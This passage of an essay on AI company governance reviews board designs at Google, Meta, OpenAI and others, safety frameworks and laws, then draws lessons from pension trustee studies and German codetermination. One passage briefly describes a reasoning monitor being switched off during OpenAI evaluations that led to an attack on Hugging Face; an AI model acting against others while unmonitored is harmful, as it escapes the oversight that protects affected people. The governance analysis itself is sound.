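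Google hasn't fully explained its refusal to give up control of DeepMind, but money is a likely reason. DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019, and Google waived £1.1 billion of its debts that year. Few owners would keep paying that much for a laboratory they no longer controlled. DeepMind's founders had the most bargaining power before they sold the company, when Google still needed them to agree to the sale. Anthropic did better partly because it planned its trust early.

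Google's other attempt was much shorter. On March 26, 2019, it announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council of eight people, all chosen by the company. They included the philosopher Luciano Floridi, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson, the former diplomat William Burns, and Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. The council was to meet four times that year and advise on subjects such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning, but it had no power to stop or delay anything.

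More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition to remove James because of her statements about transgender people and immigrants. Critics also objected to Dyan Gibbens, who ran a drone company. Alessandro Acquisti, an economist who studies privacy, declined his seat. On April 4, nine days after the announcement, Google dissolved the council, saying it couldn't work as intended.

Google presumably invited James to include a conservative on the council. But because Google had picked every member, employees could read each choice as an endorsement. If several outside organisations had each had the right to name a member, Google could have defended that right without defending James. People who thought her views should disqualify her from any such body might still have objected, but Google would have found it harder to abolish the whole council over one member.

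The staff had no formal vote on the council, and OpenAI's staff had none on Sam Altman's dismissal, yet both groups got much of what they wanted within days. Employees clearly have power at AI developers, but the companies have given them few regular ways to use it, so they tend to petition or threaten to leave after the decision has been made.

### What the law requires and what companies have promised

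Very few legal rules govern who sits on an AI developer's board. Delaware's duty of oversight covers what directors do once seated, and it doesn't apply to SpaceX's directors because SpaceX is a Texas corporation.

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they identify and manage catastrophic risks. A developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, an amount Meta took in as revenue about every three minutes in 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) points out that it is unclear what counts as a violation.

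Another part of the same law may help boards more. Large developers must give employees who work on catastrophic risks an anonymous way to report dangers, and must share those reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. Boeing's directors had no regular access to employees' safety complaints before the 737 MAX crashes. Directors covered by the California law can't claim they lacked such access, though frightened employees may still not trust the channel.

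In the European Union, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, which are large-scale harms such as help with building biological weapons. The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. Under its governance measures, a developer should divide responsibility for these risks among four groups:

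- A committee of the board, or another suitable independent body, oversees how the company handles the risks.
- The executives who run research or products manage the risks in their own areas.
- An executive who doesn't run those core businesses, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors them.
- Someone such as the head of internal audit checks that all this works and arranges outside checks where appropriate.

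The code also calls for adequate staff and money, and for a culture in which employees can raise concerns. The company chooses the committee members, and the code reserves no seats for affected parties. Google signed the whole code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains these measures. Meta refused to sign. It must still obey the Act, but it can try to show that its own arrangements comply.

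In the White House accord of September 29, 2026, President Trump and six technology companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, agreed on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but nobody can enforce it in court.

These terms could still be useful, because journalists and investors can check whether a company keeps a public promise. They matter most at companies without a dedicated committee on AI safety. But Meta could presumably keep the promise with a committee of directors whom Zuckerberg elects, and an auditor whom management hires and pays has reasons to soften its criticism. The FTC settlement is stricter on both points, and a regulator can enforce it.

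### What the frameworks commit companies to

Stelling and colleagues compared the safety frameworks of twelve developers in December 2025. They scored each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria taken from risk management in fields such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. They then combined each framework's scores into a weighted total. They published supporting quotations, their reasoning and suggested improvements for all 780 scores.

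Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would score 54%. The gap between the median and this combined score was widest in risk governance, which covers who makes decisions, who challenges them and how the board oversees them. There the median was 20% and the combined score was 75%. Developers could therefore improve their governance a great deal by adopting practices their peers already use.

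Independent checks inside the companies were especially weak. The median score for having an executive dedicated to risk was 0%, and only Anthropic described such a role in detail. Seven of the twelve scored 0% on involving internal auditors. Many frameworks also used phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development, and did not make clear who had the final decision or a veto.

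A company with a low score may still be careful, because the researchers assessed what the frameworks promise, and a company may do things that its framework leaves out. Meta's audit committee, for instance, oversees an internal audit function, which may or may not examine AI risks. One of the researchers, Siméon Campos, was also the lead author of the proposal that the benchmark comes from. Still, a board should be able to find out from its own company's framework who can halt a model.

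*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) calls on companies to say publicly who inside the company can stop a system, who outside it checks the decision, and what happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it. An acceptable answer has to include a named person, a date, a number that others can measure, and a stop that someone has used or tested under independent observation. If a company has no such stop to report, it should admit that it has never stopped anything.

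No developer discussed so far clearly meets this demanding standard. OpenAI probably comes closest, because the chair of its safety committee testified to two formal delays, but he didn't identify the models or the dates. The public record on Alphabet's new risk committee consists mainly of its members' names and the number of its meetings.

Naming one person for each decision could make that person timid. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare this to surgeons who refuse very sick patients to keep their death rates low. They suggest that reviews judge whether the person disclosed the evidence and answered warnings in writing, even if the outcome was bad. They also want an outside supervisor to hold the names of those who objected, so that junior staff can speak up safely.

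One study of fifty older safeguards is more optimistic about voluntary first steps. It found that almost every safeguard began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for the others. But safeguards famous enough to study, such as football referees and trading halts on stock exchanges, are mostly ones that lasted. Google's advisory council was also a small first step by one company, and it did not last.

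### A mandatory committee and an internal auditor

Fan and Nguyen propose amending corporate law to require AI start-ups to have a safety committee on their boards. This would prevent a company from dropping the committee when it became inconvenient. Limiting the requirement to start-ups would be a mistake, though, because it would leave out Alphabet and Meta, and perhaps xAI now that a large company owns it. If a founder elects every director, the law would also need to regulate who sits on the committee and who can remove them, as the FTC did at Meta.

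A committee also needs someone to check what managers tell it. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) argues for a team independent of senior management that reports directly to the board. Many listed companies already divide risk management into three lines. Product teams manage the risks, specialists in areas such as security and compliance support and challenge them, and internal auditors tell the board whether the first two groups are doing their jobs.

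A developer's policy might require software to monitor its models' reasoning during dangerous tests. The engineers would run the tests, the safety team would set the monitoring rules, and an internal auditor would check whether the monitor was on in ten recent tests. At OpenAI in 2026, the monitor was off during the evaluations that led to the attack on Hugging Face. An auditor might have found this weeks earlier and told the directors, without needing to be an AI expert.

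Schuett also suggests that auditors could be a contact point for whistleblowers. He cites studies from other industries that link internal audit to better fraud prevention and stronger controls, but found no research on its benefits and limits at frontier AI developers. He acknowledges that audits slow work down and depend on the auditors' skill, and that senior managers can capture the auditors. The last problem is worse under a controlling founder. Even if Meta's auditors reported only to the board, Zuckerberg could replace the directors who read their reports.

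## Pension boards: professional trustees and members' trustees

AI developers have tried only a handful of board designs, each at one company and for a few years, so it's hard to say which works best. Pension funds are easier to compare because hundreds of them do much the same job, investing contributions now to pay pensions for decades, but fill their boards in very different ways. Some boards consist of professionals, some reserve seats for the members whose pensions are at stake, and many American boards also include politicians.

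### Four ways to fill a pension board

CPP Investments manages the money of the Canada Pension Plan, which covers nearly all workers outside Quebec (Government of Canada, 2025). Its directors are professionals. A nominating committee, with a federally appointed chair and one representative from each participating province, recommends candidates to the federal finance minister (CPP Investments, *About the Board*). The minister appoints directors after consulting the provincial finance ministers. The process is meant to select only people with expertise in investment, business and finance.

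Under the Government of Canada's *Canada Pension Plan Investment Board Act* (2014), directors serve for up to three years "during good behaviour", which means the government needs a reason to dismiss them early. As far as possible, no more than half the terms may end in the same year, so a new government can't quickly replace the whole board. The workers who pay into the plan influence the choice of directors only indirectly, by voting for the governments that appoint them.

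Members must nominate one third of the trustees on most boards of British workplace pension schemes, according to the Department for Work and Pensions' consultation *Trust-based pension schemes* (2025). The employer usually appoints the others. A scheme is exempt from the nomination requirement if all its trustees are independent, or if it has a single independent trustee instead of a board.

Australian funds divide their board seats equally between employees and employers. Trade unions usually represent the employees and business groups the employers. Switzerland also requires an equal split.

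American pension funds for teachers, police officers and other public employees have the most mixed boards. On average, about a third of the trustees are government officials, two fifths are plan members and a quarter are outsiders. State treasurers and some other officials get a seat as part of their job. Laws and charters fix who gets which seats, and many of these rules are decades old. The Texas teachers' fund, for example, has had the same mix since 1974.

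### Returns at 212 American funds

Andonov, Hochberg and Rauh (2018), in *Political Representation and Governance*, used this variety to study how different kinds of trustee affect a fund's returns. Their final sample covers 13,559 private equity investments made by 212 American public pension funds between 1990 and 2011. Private equity here means funds that buy whole companies, property or stakes in start-ups, and usually tie up investors' money for ten years or more.

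Private equity suits this kind of study because each investment has a clear starting year, which let the researchers match it to the people on the board at the time. Some private equity managers also do far better than others, so a board that chooses well gains a lot.

The researchers sorted trustees by who they were (officials, plan members or outsiders) and by whether they were appointed, elected or given the seat automatically. Five of the nine combinations account for nearly all the seats. The table gives each group's average share of seats, taken from a 2016 draft with a slightly smaller sample. It also gives the difference in annual return after fees associated with that group holding ten percentage points more of the board and appointed plan members holding ten points less.

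| Kind of trustee | Average share of seats | Annual return with 10 points more of the seats |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Officials appointed by another official, such as state senators | 7.6% | 0.9 points lower |
| Officials with an automatic seat, such as state treasurers | 25.4% | 0.5 points lower |
| Plan members elected by other members | 27.0% | 0.2 to 0.4 points lower |
| Outsiders appointed to the board | 24.5% | No better |
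| Plan members appointed to the board | 11.6% | Basis of comparison |

Ten percentage points is roughly one seat on an average board of nine. A fund that invested $100 million for ten years at the draft's average return of 10.4% a year would end up with about $269 million. The estimate implies that it would have about $248 million if an appointed official took one seat from an appointed plan member, and about $262 million if an elected member took that seat instead.

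### Why officials did worst

Many of the officials had good financial experience, so ignorance doesn't explain their results. Paul Silvester, a former treasurer of Connecticut, had an MBA and a professional investment qualification, and had worked as an investment banker. In 1998 the state's pension funds put $27.5 million into a private equity fund that returned eight cents on the dollar. Silvester was later convicted of taking bribes to direct pension money to certain funds.

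Few trustees commit crimes, and the study found more ordinary reasons for the gap. Boards with more officials put more money into property and venture capital funds in their own state, where politicians could hope to get credit for local jobs. For example, Ohio's public pension funds were almost the only investors in five funds raised by a Cincinnati venture capital firm between 1993 and 2000. The five funds' average annual return was slightly below zero. Boards with more officials also chose smaller funds, with less experienced managers and fewer other investors. Andonov and colleagues attribute about half of the officials' poor performance to these choices.

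Campaign money explains another part of the gap. At a $10 billion pension fund, an extra $100,000 from the finance industry to politicians on the board was associated with an annual return about a quarter of a percentage point lower. This correlation is unlikely to be a coincidence, though it leaves some of the gap unexplained.

The researchers collected biographies of 1,185 trustees at 46 of the largest funds and found that a lack of financial experience accounted for most of the elected members' lower returns. In 2014, for example, the board of the Illinois teachers' fund voted to commit up to $20 million to a venture capital fund on the motion of a school band director. He may well have been right about the investment, but little in his career had prepared him to judge it.

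Experience in asset management seems to matter a great deal. In the 2016 draft, Andonov and colleagues compared two five-person boards that were alike except that the first had one trustee who had worked in asset management and the second had two. The second board earned 1.65 percentage points more a year, at least twice the estimated loss in returns from giving one of the five seats to an elected member. Finance degrees made no significant difference once the researchers accounted for work experience.

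Trustees appointed from the general public had the most relevant experience of any group. In the draft, over 42% of them had worked in asset management. Yet they did no better than appointed plan members, and the published article suggests that they may have done worse than their experience would predict. One possible reason is that many of them worked in the local finance industry and might have had friends or clients there.

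People often miss this when they retell the study. Kiger (2019), for example, writes in *How Politicians Hurt Your Public Pension Plan* that independent professionals tend to make the best investment decisions, which the published study doesn't support. Joshua Rauh, one of the researchers, told Kiger that politicians who invest badly themselves are fairly good at appointing other people, typically outsiders who understand finance and have no conflict of interest. That is mildly encouraging for Canada, where ministers choose the directors but a committee screens the candidates.

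### How far to trust the result

A fund's history could explain both its board and its returns. For instance, a state with a weak financial sector might have few qualified outsiders to appoint and few good local investments to make. To check this, the researchers looked at company pension funds, foundations and endowments in states with many politicians on public pension boards, and found that they did no worse than their counterparts elsewhere.

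Bad returns are also unlikely to have led funds to recruit politicians. Most boards had their current mix of trustees long before private equity became a large part of their portfolios, and only 37 funds changed that mix during the study. The pattern also held among 47 funds that had kept the same board structure since at least 1985.

Risk is harder to rule out as an explanation. A fund can earn more on average by accepting a greater chance of heavy losses, and nobody can measure the risk of private equity precisely. But if the better boards had earned more only by taking more risk, they should have had more very poor investments, and in the draft they had fewer. Among boards with no automatic seats for officials, the worst 5% of investments trailed similar ones by at least 15.7 percentage points a year. Where officials held many such seats, the figure was 21.5 points. Risk is therefore unlikely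 to explain the whole gap, though it could explain some of it.

Andonov and colleagues also studied only one part of a pension board's work, the part where financial experience should help most. Trustees also set contribution rates, choose advisers and deal with members' complaints, and an elected member without a financial background might do some of this better than a banker. Elected members therefore probably look worse in this study than they would in one that covered all of the board's work.

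### Evidence from Australia and Britain

The British consultation also mentions a study of Australian industry funds, in which those with a higher proportion of independent directors had better financial results. The government doesn't name the study or describe its methods, and successful funds may simply find it easier to recruit independent directors. The result doesn't necessarily conflict with the American finding that outsiders did better than elected plan members but no better than appointed ones, because most other directors of Australian funds come from unions and business groups, which are free to choose people for loyalty.

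As part of a wider review of its rules for boards, Australia's financial regulator made proposals in 2025 that included a 12-year limit on a director's service, a clear record of the skills each board needs, and an outside assessment of the boards of large institutions at least every three years. They would apply to all directors, whoever chose them, and would let a fund raise its standards without taking seats from members.

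In Britain, professional trustees are replacing volunteers. The share of pension schemes with a professional trustee rose from 39% in 2021 to 53% in 2025, according to industry research cited by the Department for Work and Pensions. Of the schemes with a professional trustee, 93% said their board had the knowledge to consider a diverse range of investments, compared with 43% of those without one.

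That difference almost certainly exaggerates what professionals achieve. The schemes rated themselves, and larger schemes are better run and more likely to hire a professional. Over 90% of master trusts, which provide pensions for many unconnected employers, have a professional trustee, compared with only 10% of the smallest schemes. In surveys of defined-contribution schemes, where members' pensions depend on how their savings perform, a professional made a clear difference to small boards but little to large ones. Large schemes can already hire good advisers, whereas volunteer trustees at a small firm may have nobody else to ask.

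Professional trustees have conflicts of interest too. Of 18 professional trustee firms in one survey, 13 also sold other services, such as administration, to pension schemes. A trustee from such a firm may have to decide whether the scheme should hire the trustee's own colleagues. The market is also concentrated. Four firms have won more than half of new appointments since June 2024, and Law Debenture alone acts as trustee to 198 schemes with 6.1 million members, according to its *LawDeb Response to DWP Consultation*. If such a firm is wrong about investment, many schemes may make the same mistake.

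In 2026 the government decided not to limit how many boards a trustee can join or what else trustee firms can sell, though it will keep the number of appointments under review (A&O Shearman's *UK Pensions* (2026)). It plans to remind trustees that the advice they receive should be independent. That seems weak, because a trustee may work for the firm that sells the advice.

### How members get their seats

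American funds usually choose members' trustees in one of two ways. Some hold elections, either at an annual meeting or by postal ballot, with the candidates' biographies enclosed. Others let members nominate several people, and an official appoints one of them. The governor of Texas, for example, fills two seats on the teachers' board from three candidates nominated by school employees. In New York City, however, the heads of the three unions with the most members in the plan sit on the employees' pension board automatically.

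Unions also often nominate or recommend candidates in board elections. Anzia and Spindel point out that public employees' unions represent the same people in state and local politics. A union can find candidates, explain the issues and persuade people to vote, which members would struggle to do on their own. But its interests may differ from those of retired members or people who never joined the union.

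A ballot gives a trustee a stronger claim to speak for members only if enough of them vote. The British government admits that people are more often disengaged from their pensions than engaged, but its consultation gives no figures on turnout. If 5% of a scheme's 20,000 members vote and there are two candidates, the winner needs only 501 votes, which a single large office could supply. Appointing trustees from a shortlist depends less on turnout, but whoever makes the appointment can pass over the candidate likely to cause the most trouble.

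Members appointed to American boards had more relevant experience than members elected to them, and their funds earned more. Letting members nominate candidates and somebody else choose among them therefore looks promising. But only 49 of the 210 funds in the 2016 draft had any appointed members, so this is not much evidence for redesigning every board.

### How members lose their seats

Keeping the seats filled is at least as hard as designing the election. British lay trustees are mostly volunteers and generally receive expenses but no pay. Trustees of the Ohio teachers' fund in the United States also receive only expenses. In one British industry study, 85% of trustees said they might retire within three years. The Society of Pension Professionals says that lay trustees are increasingly hard to attract and keep, partly because regulators expect more of them (Professional Pensions' *SPP*).

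All British trustees have a legal duty to learn enough to do the job, and the American evidence suggests that many members' trustees lack the knowledge they need. But the Law Gazette warns that a heavier burden could further reduce the number of lay trustees. A full-time nurse who has to study investment, cyber security and pension law in her evenings may reasonably decide not to stand.

The obvious way to help member-nominated trustees is to give them paid time to study, but in November 2026 the government declined to place additional requirements on employers to provide paid time off or compensation. It will keep the question under review. It also promised better training and will require the chair of each board to assess its mix of skills, which will raise the standard expected of trustees.

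Volunteers are also losing their seats because an employer that finds a board slow or expensive can replace it with a sole trustee, a single professional firm that makes all the decisions. About 20% of defined-benefit schemes, which promise a set pension, now have one. A scheme with an independent sole trustee is exempt from the one-third rule, so its members lose the right to nominate anyone. Members of several large schemes complained to a parliamentary committee in 2023 that they had lost their say in this way.

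The government now plans to require employers to get the existing board's approval before switching to a sole trustee, with a procedure for settling disputes if the board refuses. This is a sensible protection because it gives members' trustees some say in whether their seats continue, although the other trustees could outvote them.

Members' trustees are rarely removed for misconduct. They are much more likely to leave because they are tired or their scheme has been reorganised. The Pensions Regulator can suspend trustees, ban people who are not fit to serve, or appoint a new trustee with exclusive powers. In the year before the consultation, it banned one person and suspended nobody. It often prefers to negotiate, so these figures may understate its influence.

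Consolidation also threatens members' seats. About 30 master trusts now account for over 90% of memberships in trust-based defined-contribution schemes. The company that founded or funds a master trust usually appoints its trustees, most of them professionals. Members may work for thousands of different employers and share only a pension provider. Nest, a very large British scheme, collects members' views through a panel instead of giving them seats on the board.

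Maggie Rodger, co-chair of the Association of Member Nominated Trustees, wants members to have at least a third of the board seats in every trust-based scheme, whatever its size or structure (Professional Pensions' *AMNT* (2026)). mallowstreet's *DWP proposes trustee tenure limits and administrator register* reports that she thinks a seat on the board is the most effective way for members to be heard. She is probably right that a seat is stronger than a panel, because trustees can ignore a panel's views. It's less clear how two million members who don't know each other would choose someone to fill it.

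### Are members' trustees worth having?

Supporters of members' trustees argue that these trustees have a personal stake in the scheme, know how members live, and can stand up to the employer. Poor investment returns would be a serious cost, so the trustees need to provide these benefits in practice.

The argument about trust has some support, since members did complain when they lost their trustees. But their complaints don't show that the scheme was worse run afterwards, and most members may not know who their trustees are. Professional trustees were also the more diverse group in a survey by the British regulator. Of the professionals, 29% were women, compared with 23% of other trustees, and they were more likely to be under 45 or from an ethnic minority. Members' trustees may know members' lives well, but on average they differ a good deal from the membership in age, sex and ethnicity.

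Trustees' knowledge of a scheme's members is hard to measure, but it is clearly valuable for some decisions. A scheme might plan to move all its services online to save £200,000 a year. A trustee who used to work on the factory floor could point out that many of the older pensioners don't use the internet and would stop reporting changes of address. An outsider could learn this from a survey, but only if she thought to ask.

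The best reason to keep members' seats may be that members' trustees don't owe their positions to the employer, so they are freer to resist it. Andonov and colleagues cite a study of British company schemes in which Cocco and Volpin documented conflicts of interest among company executives who served as trustees. The American results are consistent with this, because state governments sponsor the funds and state officials did worst.

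Britain is about to test this on a large scale. Around four in five defined-benefit schemes have more money than they need, with a total surplus of about £160 billion, according to LBC's *New flexibilities over pension surpluses will benefit economy, says minister*. New rules, due in April 2027 if Parliament approves them, will make it easier to pay some of the surplus to employers or members, but trustees will have to agree.

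Suppose a scheme has a surplus of £50 million. The employer wants £40 million for a new factory, while pensioners want larger increases because inflation has eroded their pensions. Trustees appointed by the employer may favour the factory. A professional sole trustee has a duty to the members, but the employer may have chosen the firm and may recommend it to others. A pensioner on the board would probably argue for the increases, but she would also gain from them, and the law requires her to consider younger members, who might prefer to keep the money in the scheme as a reserve.

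A professional trustee who is truly independent could resist the employer as well as a members' trustee could, and might negotiate better. So the case for members' trustees depends partly on who appoints the professionals. It is strong where the employer appoints them and weaker in a system like Canada's, where several governments share the choice and no employer controls it.

Representation can also bring members' values, not just their interests, into decisions. Hoepner and Schopohl (2019) found that American state pension funds with Democratic-leaning members held more shares in companies with good records on social responsibility, especially where Democrats dominated the state government. Some people will see this as democracy and others as misuse of pension money. Either way, trustees for an affected group may pursue goals that a comparison of returns doesn't measure.

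### From pension boards to AI developers

For AI developers, the most useful finding is that members of the affected group can do as well as outsiders if somebody selects them for the job. A developer's staff could nominate three colleagues or outside experts with suitable experience, and an independent panel could choose one as a director. The developer should pay for her time and training, and give her access to technical advice. The founder shouldn't make the final choice, because he would have good reason to pick the candidate least likely to disagree with him.

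The state officials' poor results are a reason for caution about board seats for "the public". The officials were supposed to look after taxpayers, who usually have to pay if a pension fund runs short. Taxpayers are too numerous and distracted to watch a pension board closely, but local businesses and campaign donors do. Similarly, a director meant to represent the billions of people affected by AI would hear constantly from the company, its customers and politicians who wanted a data centre in their district, but almost never from the people she represented.

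British experience also suggests specifying in advance who can abolish a representative seat. A company could keep its promise to give workers a director but make the seat worthless by moving important decisions to a body that has no workers' representative. Britain's planned rule on sole trustees would be easy to copy, but at a company where the founder elects most of the directors, the affected group would need its own veto.

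The comparison fails because an AI developer cannot list everyone it affects. A pension scheme has a list of its members and can send each of them a ballot. An AI developer could do the same for its employees and perhaps its paying users, but not for people deceived by a fraudster using its model, or for people not yet born. Larger pension schemes already struggle to represent scattered members, and AI developers would find representation much harder.

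Pension promises can also be valued in money. An actuary can estimate the cost of paying £10,000 a year to a 60-year-old for the rest of her life, which gives trustees a shared figure to discuss even when they disagree about other things. There is no such figure for the chance that a new model helps someone build a weapon, or for the value of the medical research it might speed up. Andonov and colleagues could compare pension boards because all of them were trying to earn investment returns. Directors of an AI developer may disagree about what they are trying to achieve, which makes it harder to judge afterwards who was right.

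Most importantly, a pension fund can usually repair its mistakes. In a defined-benefit scheme, the employer is ultimately responsible for making sure there is enough money (Brodies, *DB Pension Scheme Surpluses*, 2026). Many British schemes went from deficit to surplus within a decade, partly through employers' contributions. Inexperienced trustees are less risky when the employer can replace the money lost on a bad investment over the next ten or fifteen years, but an AI developer cannot retrieve a stolen model by putting in more money.

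The cost of even a repairable mistake can fall on people who had no say in it. In 1999 CalPERS, California's largest public pension fund, had 128% of the assets it needed, and the state raised pensions for police officers, firefighters and others, including for years they had already worked. The dot-com bubble burst the following year. Many American states protect promised pensions by law, so when investments earn less than expected, much of the cost passes to taxpayers, some of whom were children when the promise was made. Giving today's members seats on a pension board does not by itself protect the people who will pay later, even though such boards are used to thinking in decades.

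## German supervisory boards: seats elected by workers

Under a system called codetermination, German law gives board seats to workers at ordinary companies. Their interests can conflict with those of shareholders, customers and neighbours, whereas the members of a pension scheme mostly want the same thing from it. The system has existed in roughly its present form since 1976.

### Two boards

Large German companies have two boards. The management board runs the business. The supervisory board appoints, monitors and dismisses the managers, sets their pay and approves major decisions such as large investments. Nobody may sit on both, as the lorry maker Daimler Truck explains in describing its own structure. A chief executive therefore cannot also be chairman, as Mark Zuckerberg is at Meta.

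Workers elect members of the supervisory board only. The *Act on the Co-determination of Employees* (1976), Germany's main law on the subject, gives them half the seats at companies with more than 2,000 employees. The *Act on One-Third Participation of Employees in the Supervisory Board* (2004) covers smaller companies, and the *Act on the Co-determination of Employees in the Supervisory and Management Boards* (1951) covers coal and steel companies.

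| Company | Workers' share of the supervisory board | What happens if the sides disagree |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 500 employees | None, except at some older stock corporations | No workers' side |
| 501 to 2,000 employees | One third | Shareholders' members have the majority |
| More than 2,000 employees | Half of 12, 16 or 20 seats | The chair can break a tie |
| Coal, iron and steel, more than 1,000 employees | Five of 11 seats in the standard case | A neutral member can break a tie |

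The general laws exempt companies whose direct and main aims are political, religious, charitable, educational or scientific. A German equivalent of the OpenAI Foundation would probably be exempt. A company that sells chatbot subscriptions would find it harder to show that its main aim is scientific.

### A tied vote on a board of twenty

A company with 30,000 employees has twenty supervisory board members, ten for the shareholders and ten for the workers. Suppose its managers want to spend €2 billion on a factory in Mexico, and the workers' members fear that German jobs will move there. The board ties 10–10, votes again on the same question and ties again. The chair then has a casting vote and uses it in favour, so the factory is approved by 11 votes to 10.

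The chair normally comes from the shareholders' side. Electing a chair takes the votes of two thirds of the board, or 14 members. If nobody gets 14 votes, the shareholders' members alone choose the chair and the workers' members choose the vice-chair, who never has a casting vote.

The shareholders' side therefore wins whenever it votes together. If one of its ten members votes with the workers against the Mexico proposal, the proposal fails 11 to 9. The workers' side can split too, especially since one of its ten seats belongs to a senior manager.

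Appointing or dismissing a top manager takes longer. The first vote requires 14 votes, so even if the shareholders' side is united, it needs four of the workers' members. If the vote fails, a committee with two members from each side has a month to make a proposal, and 11 votes are then enough. If that vote fails too, the chair gets a casting vote. The workers can't save a chief executive this way, but they can make the board talk to them first. OpenAI's directors evidently didn't do this with their staff before dismissing the chief executive in November 2023.

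Ties seem to be unusual, since *Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2019) cites accounts that supervisory boards often decide unanimously. But members who know they will lose may prefer to bargain for a concession and then vote yes. The union IG Metall complains that shareholders now too often outvote the workers instead of talking to them, and wants to abolish the casting vote. A tied proposal would then fail, giving each side a veto.

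### The neutral member in coal and steel

The 1951 law deals with ties differently, by adding an eleventh board member who belongs to neither side. Shareholders and workers each have four representatives and one outsider among the other ten. Neither the eleventh member nor the two outsiders may work for the company, a union or an employers' association, or have a significant economic interest in the company.

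The other ten members propose the eleventh by a majority vote that must include at least three members from each side. If they can't agree, each side picks two people for a conciliation committee, which has a month to suggest three names. The shareholders' meeting must choose one of them unless it has important reasons to refuse, and a court can review those reasons. If the court upholds a second refusal, or the committee suggests nobody, the shareholders choose alone.

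Shareholders therefore make the final decision here too, but only after a process long and public enough to discourage them from stalling. The neutral member is hard to remove, because three board members have to ask a court, which must find good cause.

The law also makes it hard for a company to end worker representation by shrinking below the threshold or moving into another line of business. The workers keep their seats until the company has failed to meet the conditions for six financial years in a row. British pension members have no comparable protection and can lose their right to nominate trustees when the employer switches to a sole trustee.

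### How workers fill their seats and keep them

On a board of twenty, the workers' ten seats go to seven employees and three union representatives. The seven employees must be adults who have worked for the company for at least a year, and one of them must be a member of the senior staff. The union representatives can come from outside the company.

At companies with up to 8,000 employees, workers normally elect their board members directly. At larger ones they elect delegates, roughly one for every 90 voters, who then choose the board members. A twentieth of the workforce can demand a vote on switching to the other method. That vote counts only if at least half the workforce takes part, a turnout most pension ballots would not reach.

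For the seats reserved for unions and senior staff, a small group nominates candidates and a larger one elects them. Senior staff vote on their own candidates and, if there is only one list, put forward two for the seat. The delegates, most of whom represent ordinary employees, then pick one. If unions submit a single list, they likewise have to name at least twice as many candidates as there are seats. This process makes sure that the candidates understand the small group's work while still letting the larger group reject somebody it doesn't trust.

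Members elected by workers serve the same terms as those elected by shareholders, which German company law limits to about five years. Shareholders can't remove them. Removing an employee from the board early requires a petition from three quarters of the employees in that person's group, then a three-quarters majority of the votes in a secret ballot. For a union representative, the petition has to come from the union that proposed that person. A member who agrees to an unpopular compromise is therefore unlikely to lose the seat before the next election.

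An employee who leaves the company automatically loses the seat, so an employer could in theory remove a troublesome board member by sacking her. The 1976 law forbids companies to obstruct workers' members in their board work or disadvantage them for it, including in their careers. It doesn't mention dismissal, but sacking a member for how she voted would clearly disadvantage her. Many workers' members also sit on the works council, the elected body that represents staff, and German law gives council members extra protection against dismissal.

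### What a third of the seats does

Economists used to expect workers' seats to discourage investment. Say an owner can buy a machine for €10 million that will produce €12 million of value. If workers can use their power to claim a third of that value once the machine is in place, the owner gets back only €8 million and won't buy it. In 1979 Jensen and Meckling predicted that codetermined companies would struggle to raise capital and that workers would gradually consume the companies' assets.

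A political compromise made it possible to test this. Until 1994, even small German stock corporations had to give workers a third of the seats. The government wanted to end this requirement for all companies with up to 500 employees, and the opposition wanted to keep it. They agreed that existing companies would keep their workers' seats and that those founded on or after August 10, 1994 would have none until they grew past 500 employees.

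Jäger and colleagues (2021) compared companies founded in the two years before that date with companies founded in the two years after. The two groups should otherwise have been much alike. The parties reached their compromise only in late May, which left founders little time to delay, and the researchers found no jump in new companies after the date. They also made a second comparison with private limited companies, whose rules hadn't changed, in case companies founded in 1993 differed from those founded in 1995 for other reasons.

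The reform clearly changed who sat on boards. Among small listed companies, workers held 29% of the seats at older companies and about 3% at newer ones. But the reform barely changed pay. In the August 2020 version of the study, companies with workers' seats paid 0.4% to 2.3% more than those without, after adjusting for the kinds of people they employed. These differences were too small to distinguish from zero, and the more precise estimates ruled out a gain of more than about 4%.

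Investment didn't fall either. Companies with workers' seats had roughly 55% to 80% more fixed assets per worker, such as buildings, machines and patents. The margin of error is so large that the true difference could be close to zero or more than 100%. The researchers found no sign of higher or lower profits, and companies with workers' seats were about as likely to survive as those without.

The prediction that workers would use up the company's capital looks wrong, at least when they have a third of the seats. The seats also did less to raise pay than their supporters hoped. One explanation is that the workers' members can't win a vote on their own with a third of the seats. Another is that they wanted secure jobs more than higher wages and argued for investment at home, which would fit the larger stock of assets. Jäger and colleagues also cite an older survey in which companies said they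 accepted workers' members largely for their knowledge of the business.

### Half the seats at large companies

Gorton and Schmid (2004) reached a much less favourable result in *Capital, Labor, and The Firm*. They found that companies where workers had half the seats traded on the stock market at a 31% discount to those where workers had a third. An earlier version, *Class Struggle inside the Firm* (2000, revised 2002), gives 26% and explains the method in more detail.

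Gorton and Schmid studied large listed German companies from 1989 to 1993 and compared each one's stock market value with the value of its equity in its accounts. Companies where workers held half the supervisory board seats had higher wage bills and more employees for the same sales. Gorton and Schmid concluded that workers were using their power to resist lay-offs and pay cuts, and that shareholders responded by having the company borrow more, which left less cash to bargain over.

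The two studies measured different changes. Workers who go from no seats to a third can take part in the board's discussions, but the shareholders' representatives can still easily outvote them. Once workers go from a third to half, one wavering shareholder representative can defeat a plan. The companies also differed, since fewer than 7% of those founded after the 1994 reform had reached 500 employees, while Gorton and Schmid studied some of the largest businesses in Germany, which had more to share out and more jobs to defend.

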